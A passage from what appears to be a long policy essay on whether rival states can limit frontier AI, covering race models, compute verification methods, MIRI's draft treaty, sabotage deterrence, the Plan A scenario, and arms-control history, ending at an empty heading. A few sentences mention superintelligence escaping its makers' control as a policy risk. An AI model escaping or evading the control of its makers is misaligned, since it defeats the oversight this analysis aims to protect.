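Secrecy can also hide that a company has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that cannot restart after stopping and learn of each other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a company that stops may wait too long for its rival to notice and follow.

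Mistrust is more damaging. Each company may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. In one example, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. If each company thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is rational enough to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however good the monitoring is.

With slightly more trust, better monitoring can do harm. Suppose each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If news of a stop takes more than 28 months on average to arrive, both companies may be willing to stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, each would rather continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, a company does better by stopping first. The problem disappears in this example once each company puts the chance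 that its rival is rational at 12% or more. The example is therefore a weak objection to monitoring between governments that already have some trust in each other, but it suggests that slightly better inspection is not always an improvement.

### Agreements that weaken with time

A pause can also become harder to keep even while everyone obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines two countries that stop developing more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower cheated immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it can learn less from the leader as the gap closes.

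But both countries continue to add compute during the pause. After two years, the same follower could catch up in 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. In the example, cooperation is worthwhile only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months. After nearly 19 months, it would take less than that, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

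Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer pause of five years. A pause that also limited the growth of compute should last longer, since that growth shortens the catch-up time.

A closer race leaves less time from the start. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, not as estimates, so the 19 months are not a forecast. But any pause that lets compute grow will have the same problem.

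### Danger that accumulates

Time can also strengthen the reasons for restraint. Root's study of the United States and China starts with a one-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds new conditions. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike each make the rivalry more unstable. But when the risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors build up over time, they can give the two countries reason to cooperate on preventing that spread. This would be easier to agree on than limits on their own development, because both could keep racing.

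Accumulating danger can weaken restraint, because a company that expects disaster anyway has less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after development stops. A company then stops only when continuing would raise profits by no more than the yearly increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and another year of development would permanently add one percentage point to the annual risk. If the annual risk is already 2%, the company stops when further development would raise profits by less than 8.3% a year. If it is already 20%, the gain must be below 3.3% for the company to stop.

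*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be, because each fears coming second and all would suffer the same disaster. Similarly, in the RAND model, a country whose rival accelerates suffers the shared harm whatever it does itself. The size of a catastrophe can restrain a country only if the country's own choice affects how likely the catastrophe is.

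### Where the models agree and conflict

In nearly all these models, including the RAND two-country model, restraint is easier when a player gains less from extra speed or risk. This happens in the first model when µ is large, in the second when luck matters more, and in Fudenberg and Koh's when safety research progresses quickly. Mutual racing often remains an equilibrium even when restraint is one too, so a government cannot assume that restraint will follow once the danger is great enough to justify it.

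The effect of rivalry is less certain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity always increases the danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a larger β means that each company suffers more from its rival's progress. This makes racing together less profitable, so pacing becomes possible at a lower hazard. The results differ because the teams in the older model cannot agree to slow down, and one of them always builds the AI.

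The models conflict most sharply over the effects of information. In the two models where it can do the most harm, the information is about capability, and the players choose their safety levels once. They cannot reward or punish each other, so what they learn only tells them how hard they have to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, the players can respond to each other, and information lets them see whether a rival has kept its side of an understanding. Governments should therefore perhaps reveal whether they are complying with a limit but conceal exactly how capable their best systems are. In practice it is hard to reveal one without the other, because an inspector who counts chips to check for cheating also learns who is ahead.

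Much of this depends on quantities nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from discoveries that spread from the leader, but that figure was obtained by fitting the model to assumed catch-up times. Nobody knows how fast safety is advancing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, or where the threshold lies. Two governments that placed the threshold differently would disagree about whether they were pacing or racing.

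The estimates of danger vary most. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months of unrestrained development in the main scenario, and 25% in a lower one. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk for a winner that races. The lag between a company's best internal model and its best public one should be much easier to measure than the danger, if the company gives outside evaluators access.

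## Whether violations can be detected and punished

A state that agrees to limit AI will want to check that its rival is complying, but inspectors who can confirm this may also learn how to attack the country they visit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. A state can usually prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect, so fear of cheating alone does not explain why such limits are rare.

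States refuse inspections that would reveal too much. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly try to build a weapon while the other watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A deal is worth *S* more to the two states together than no deal, and the watching state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving out discounting, the other state complies if

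[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and λ is 5%. The watching state needs at least a 16% chance of detecting each failed attempt. If the weapon is worth twice as much, this minimum rises to 42%. If *G* stays at 100 but each attempt is twice as likely to succeed, the minimum is 39%.

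In the model, closer inspection makes cheating easier to catch, but it may also reveal military weaknesses, which gives the inspecting state more to gain from attacking. Past some point, that state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, so the other state won't allow inspection that close. A deal is possible only if inspectors can catch cheating without reaching that point. If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two states could always find a sufficient level of inspection.

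AI looks difficult on both counts. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead would be decisive, *G* is very large and inspection has to be very good. A data centre also contains a lot that a rival would want to see, including the designs of the best models and any work the armed forces do there.

### Technology with many uses

The trade-off is worse when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, because inspectors have to look more closely. It is also worse when armies and businesses use the technology for many purposes, because a close look exposes more unrelated secrets. Nuclear technology has mainly the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Warships have mainly the second, since a shipyard holds many secrets but anyone can tell a battleship from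 a cargo ship. States have managed to limit nuclear technology and warships, but they have almost never limited technologies with both problems, such as drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons.

AI seems to belong with the technologies that states have failed to limit. The same model can write software for a bank or an air force, and an inspector might have to study its inner workings to find out which. This is a strong argument against trying to verify limits on military AI, but a weaker one against a limit on the size of training runs, which would apply whatever the model was for. The inspector would only need to know how much computing a data centre does. Because the data centre may serve banks and armies, the inspection equipment has to measure the computing without exposing their data.

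States could also restrict harmful acts, such as cyberattacks on power grids, instead of the technology itself. Other states can often see the effects of an act, so they need fewer inspections. But they can respond only after the damage is done, which would be too late if someone had lost control of a superintelligence.

### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips. They think governments could do the first two with existing methods, at least if they were willing to shut down anything they could not check. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

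New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would also need access to Chinese factories such as SMIC's.

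A delay-based check can help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive. It suggests that governments could test such methods by using them to enforce American export controls before an international agreement depended on them.

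Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Meters can record a data centre's power use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. A company can also keep records of its training runs, and inspectors can repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. If 5% of the parts were false, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But this test covers only the chips and runs that the company has declared.

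*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. The method does not require the two sides to trust the same processor, which matters because each government may suspect the other of tampering with the chips.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Usable now | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
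| Video tour directed by an auditor | Whether declared chips are present | Fairly established | The owner controls the site |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Reliable above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Delay-based check | Roughly where a chip is | Novel | What the chip is doing |
| Repeating parts of training runs | Whether training records are true | In development | Undeclared chips |
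| Recording a cluster's traffic | What enters and leaves | In development | Data that someone carries in by hand |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could begin physical inspections now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which would test samples of hardware and look continuously for deception, are not yet feasible. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would require building special verification hardware and installing it in the data centres. An agreement signed tomorrow would therefore have to rely heavily on human inspection, which is also the method most likely to expose secrets.

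### What would escape

Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Governments could do better with sales records, building permits and spies, but smaller sites would leave fewer traces.

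Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve half of that. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would take just over two days to perform 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. A site with 1,000 chips would take a little over three weeks and would be much harder to find.

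Even a complete count of chips can miss improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same capability from less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers trying to reach the frontier would probably need more chips and would be easier to detect.

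Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, and many of these methods depend on people. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier. Governments could interview them, place auditors in their companies, and offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The payments would be modelled on an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI could also review a company's code and report only violations, so that inspectors would not see the rest.

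These methods will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might talk. Internal use of AI is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business, because a data centre that runs thousands of AI researchers may do much the same kind of computing as one that answers customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to read what the models are writing, which is what a company or an army would most want to hide.

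### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement that tries to close these gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with other countries joining later. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

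The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers had already exceeded the ceiling with DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would move AI chips into monitored data centres and ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴, so a permitted cluster would pose little risk under the original thresholds. But satellites reliably detect only sites at least about 600 times larger. The coalition would have to find smaller banned clusters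 through supply records, power monitoring, whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This is its most intrusive part, but without it the thresholds would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would be as effective as one of 10²⁴ is now. A single discovery could match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

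Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. If they could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. This would make verification easier, but at considerable economic cost. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

A country that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could disrupt its AI development by other means. These threats are more convincing against a small country than against the two leaders, the United States and China. Sanctions between them would hurt both, and neither could easily force the other to stop.

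The draft focuses on training because it assumes governments will act before anyone builds AI that can automate much of AI research. Scher and colleagues write that if such AI existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive measures. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving suggests that such AI is close. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore need inspections that the 2025 draft was meant to avoid.

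### When limits should end

MIRI's limits would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting them, including a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what their makers intend and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, but the draft leaves the details open. A country that was falling behind in other fields might see a consensus sooner than its rival did.

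Governments could instead agree to pause development for a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for resuming. Its scientists would have time to learn what safe development requires, and neither government would have to accept conditions that nobody yet understood. Each could keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

If the limits last for a fixed period, each country has a reason to cheat a little before the other does, as in any game with a known last round. The organisation's conditions would therefore have to replace the original limits when the period ended. A right to withdraw also needs a long notice period, since a government might otherwise leave as soon as it was ready to race.

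### Compliance inside China

China's leaders could sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to make their own officials and companies obey it. Treaty proposals often rely on independent national regulators, but Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days before it was due and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Beijing can restrain a powerful company quickly when it wants to, but it is less certain that a regulator would do so if senior officials preferred to ignore a violation.

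Local governments may also have different priorities from Beijing. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. A successful AI laboratory brings a province investment and prestige, so local officials might help it delay an inspection or file a misleading report. The laboratory might also evade a compute threshold without their help, by training several models that each fell below it and then combining them.

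This matters for trust as well as compliance, because Washington might not be able to tell a provincial cover-up from a secret national programme. If it mistook a provincial cover-up for a national programme, it could abandon an agreement that Beijing was trying to keep.

Compliance is still possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that are not independent of the party. An AI agreement could likewise rely on competent officials whose work foreigners can check. Beijing could send central inspection teams to the provinces and use the existing party committees inside technology companies. Foreign inspectors who counted chips themselves would depend less on local reports, but they would need access to many more places, and a government that guards its secrets closely will find that harder to accept.

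### Deterrence by sabotage

Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the leading powers already face this threat.

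The threat does not require a treaty, but it has to be reliable if the prize is large. Suppose a successful bid is worth *V*, a sabotaged one costs *L*, and rivals detect and stop a bid with probability *q*. The threat deters a state when

*q* ≥ *V*/(*V* + *L*).

Rivals need to stop only half of all bids if a state would gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage, but 90% if it would gain nine times as much.

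Hidden projects make such a high rate difficult to reach, because nobody can sabotage a data centre they have not found. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their data centres or put them underground. It worsens the trade-off between transparency and security too, because inspectors counting a country's chips need the same map that saboteurs would need to destroy them.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a training run that could lead to superintelligence may look much like one for a commercial model. A government might therefore wait too long or attack a harmless project. A numerical limit, such as MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, would be a clearer threshold than a "bid for dominance", though it measures the danger less directly.

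Sabotage could also start a war, especially if it meant bombing a nuclear-armed country. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to escalate, which is a reason to begin with them. But they may only delay a project, and its engineers may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, in which case their government will not know that the attack was a warning.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other and make their AI industries easy to destroy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

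Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal should work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep developing AI under a capability ceiling that both governments raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on controlling superintelligence.

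The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Even if China hid the other 1.5%, Alexander writes, a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's researchers object to this kind of reasoning because they think the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted, 1.5% would be about 300,000. If each performed like an H100, together they could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about two hours.

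The two groups reach different conclusions partly because their plans differ. MIRI wants development to stop, so a hidden project would be the only one moving forward. Under Plan A, the audited projects keep advancing with far more chips, and a hidden one would struggle to overtake them. Plan A therefore addresses the risk of a decisive military advantage better than the risk of losing control, since a hidden system could escape its makers without being the most capable in the world.

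Plan A would punish cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. New data centres might have remote switches, or might have to be built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as a version of MAIM. But under Plan A both governments would agree to the arrangement in advance, so neither would have to find the other's data centres or bomb its territory.

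The arrangement is also meant to solve a problem described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. During the slowdown, companies would accumulate chips and knowledge of algorithms they were not allowed to use. If the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be much faster than one today. The same problem arises in Gan's model with any pause that lets compute grow. Forethought considers it a minor problem if racing now would almost certainly be fatal, but a serious one if the present danger is closer to 10%. Destroying the new chips would bring the countries closer to where they started, although they would still have the algorithms. Another solution would be to restrict the growth of compute from the beginning and worry less about algorithms. Plan A does the opposite because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to secret projects.

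The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn continually while in use. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree, and the two presidents shout at and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to give each other the power to damage their economies on such terms, and that one of them might use the threat for unrelated purposes. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' chips could leave China relatively stronger.

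Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a starting point for negotiations, but it doesn't make the threat more credible. A president who could punish China only by losing a large part of the American economy would probably ignore a minor violation, and China's leaders could expect that. The two countries would need lighter penalties for minor violations, such as suspending deliveries of new chips to the offender or lowering its share of permitted computing.

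Verification is the other weak point. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. Even if he is right, each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips and believe that inspectors were not spying.

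The monitoring equipment could also give governments access to almost everything that people and businesses do with AI. The plan would protect some of this use by forbidding providers to store records of it, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the two governments could drop that protection and keep the rest of the plan. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. That would make the inspections easier for both countries to accept, but it would also give companies more opportunity to disguise forbidden research as ordinary business.

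## What past arms control shows

Rival states have often tried to limit their weapons, so we can check the claim that rivalry rules out restraint against history. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's study for CNAS lists 44 attempts, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if there were a few violations or no treaty.

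| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Nuclear weapons in space, blinding lasers, limits on US and Soviet missile launchers |
| Largely or generally successful | 9 | Chemical weapons, biological weapons, the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Held for a time | 6 | Navies between the world wars, missile defences |
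| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, submarine attacks on merchant ships |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows |

Of the 41 arms control attempts with a known outcome, 25 (about 61%) succeeded at least broadly. Many of these successes involved weapons that armies did not much want, which makes the success rate less encouraging.

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most in arms control. States weigh that value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising the weapon is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons because they are uniquely powerful.

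Fear of retaliation does more than law to keep states within limits. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the rules, the other almost always did too.

Simple bans last better than complicated rules. Three measures in the CNAS list regulated how countries could use weapons they were allowed to keep (submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons), and none was a clear success. All four bans on putting weapons somewhere new (Antarctica, space, the moon and the seabed) succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union kept some complicated agreements, but these involved only two main parties and applied in peacetime.

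Even the narrow limits on military AI that Lamberth and Scharre favour would be hard to check, because a country could change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors left. One answer is to limit something outsiders can see. Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Limits on computing could work similarly. Even imperfect controls might be enough, since a cheat would need many chips to train a leading model. But once someone has trained a model, others can copy it and run it with much less computing than training required.

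Scharre and Lamberth write about military AI. Governments value frontier development much more, so by Scharre and Lamberth's main factor, a limit on it should be harder to achieve. On the other hand, frontier AI could escape the control of the state that built it, which may give states a reason for restraint that they lacked with most of the weapons in the survey.

### Battleships

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, the United States was building one that would overtake it, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its fleet. All three feared the cost of a race. Britain also had large war debts, and the US Senate was pressing for a disarmament conference. When the conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some still under construction.

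The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of large warships in a ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy each got about a third of the British figure. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. The treaty had no inspections, but the CNAS study suggests that the signatories expected to watch each other's shipyards, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

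The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead of battleships. A conference on smaller ships failed in 1927, but another in London reached agreement in 1930. By then many Japanese officers resented that their country was allowed a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi weeks after his government ratified the London treaty. Japan let the limits expire in 1936. It then built the Yamato, the heaviest battleship in history, in such secrecy that other navies badly underestimated it.

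Five rival naval powers limited their main weapon for 14 years without inspectors. The limits lasted while each government wanted to save money, and ended when one of them wanted a larger navy more than the savings. A US–China agreement that froze the American lead in AI would give China the lower rank, as the naval limits gave Japan. China would probably want something in return, as Japan did, and its leaders would have to defend that rank at home for as long as the agreement lasted.

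### The first atomic bombs

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. That June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. Under his plan, no government could veto the punishment of a violator. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

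Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out how to enforce the ban afterwards.

Each government was asking the other to go first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in the world without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one. Even if both governments had kept their word, American scientists would still have had knowledge that Soviet scientists lacked.

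Neither government did much to reassure the other. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he had spies inside the Manhattan Project. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

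Historians still argue over whether the American or Soviet government was serious about the Baruch Plan, but it is the closest of these cases to a ban on superintelligence. It tried to stop a potentially decisive technology while one state was ahead, and it failed completely. It is also a bad precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal from a position of strength. The American lead turned out to be four years, twice what he hopes for, and the Soviet Union chose to catch up. He could reply that a handful of atomic bombs was not decisive enough to make Stalin give in, but that superintelligence would be decisive enough to make China do so.

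Deciding who goes first is easier when each side can give up a little at a time. A country with thousands of warheads can scrap a hundred and wait for its rival to do the same, so it never risks much at once. A country with nine bombs, or a single leading AI project, would find it harder to move in such small steps. This is a good reason to base an AI agreement on chips, which governments can remove from use in small batches.

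### Nuclear tests

By the late 1950s the United States had a larger arsenal than the Soviet Union, but both countries were testing hydrogen bombs. Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in American children's baby teeth. Protests grew, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders another reason to seek an agreement.

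The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Both could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union at least seven times a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three inspections because he thought the Americans would use them to spy, an example of the trade-off between transparency and security.

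Once American, Soviet and British negotiators set aside underground tests in July 1963, they took less than two weeks to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty held, and fallout declined. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. American military leaders had made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

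Governments could similarly limit only the large AI training runs that they can detect. They might agree to this quickly, but developers would put more effort into what the agreement left out, such as better algorithms tested on small clusters of chips. The test ban made people healthier but didn't slow the arms race much, and an AI limit with a gap of that size might not even reduce the main danger.

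Nuclear testing is a more encouraging precedent for states' motives to show restraint, because fallout harmed the testing country's own citizens as well as its rivals, as loss of control of AI would. However, scientists could track fallout by measuring strontium in children's teeth, and nobody has a comparable way to measure how close an AI project is to disaster.

### Missiles and missile defences

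The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles in the early 1960s, but by 1972 the Soviet Union had more of them on land. Each country could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so more missiles added little to its security. Both governments worried more about missile defences, because if one country learned to shoot missiles down, the other would have to build many more to get through, or might fear that it could no longer retaliate.

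In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and allowed new submarine launchers only as replacements for older ones. The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites against ballistic missiles, later reduced to one. Neither country had to admit inspectors, so both relied on satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

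Domestic opposition made the ABM Treaty easier for the United States to accept. People near the planned defence sites had protested, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the system. President Nixon therefore gave up defences that Congress might have refused to pay for anyway.

Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT I limited only launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on chips would leave a similar gap, because states could still advance AI with better algorithms.

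Satellites caught one serious violation of the ABM Treaty. In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the breach six years later and then dismantled the radar. The treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

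The two rivals agreed on these limits only after building missiles for more than a decade, when each already had enough to deter an attack. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, there may be no such period of balance in which to negotiate.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons, including their development. The United States gave up little by signing, because Nixon had already renounced biological weapons. American officials saw limited military use for germs, which are slow and unpredictable, when the country already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also signed and became one of the treaty's three official sponsors.

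The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines but secretly developed weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how the programme grew after the treaty. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

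In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

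CNAS classes the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That seems generous, since the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, violated it for about two decades. But the United States did not return to germ weapons when it suspected cheating, and most other countries never sought them. A violation does not necessarily restart a race if the weapon adds little to the other side's existing arsenal.

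AI resembles biology in ways that make cheating easier, because a civilian laboratory can do much the same work as a military one and needs relatively little space. But a cheat might gain more from AI. The United States could ignore its suspicions about Soviet anthrax because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, but it would probably not take the same risk with a hidden superintelligence project.

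### Technology in return for restraint

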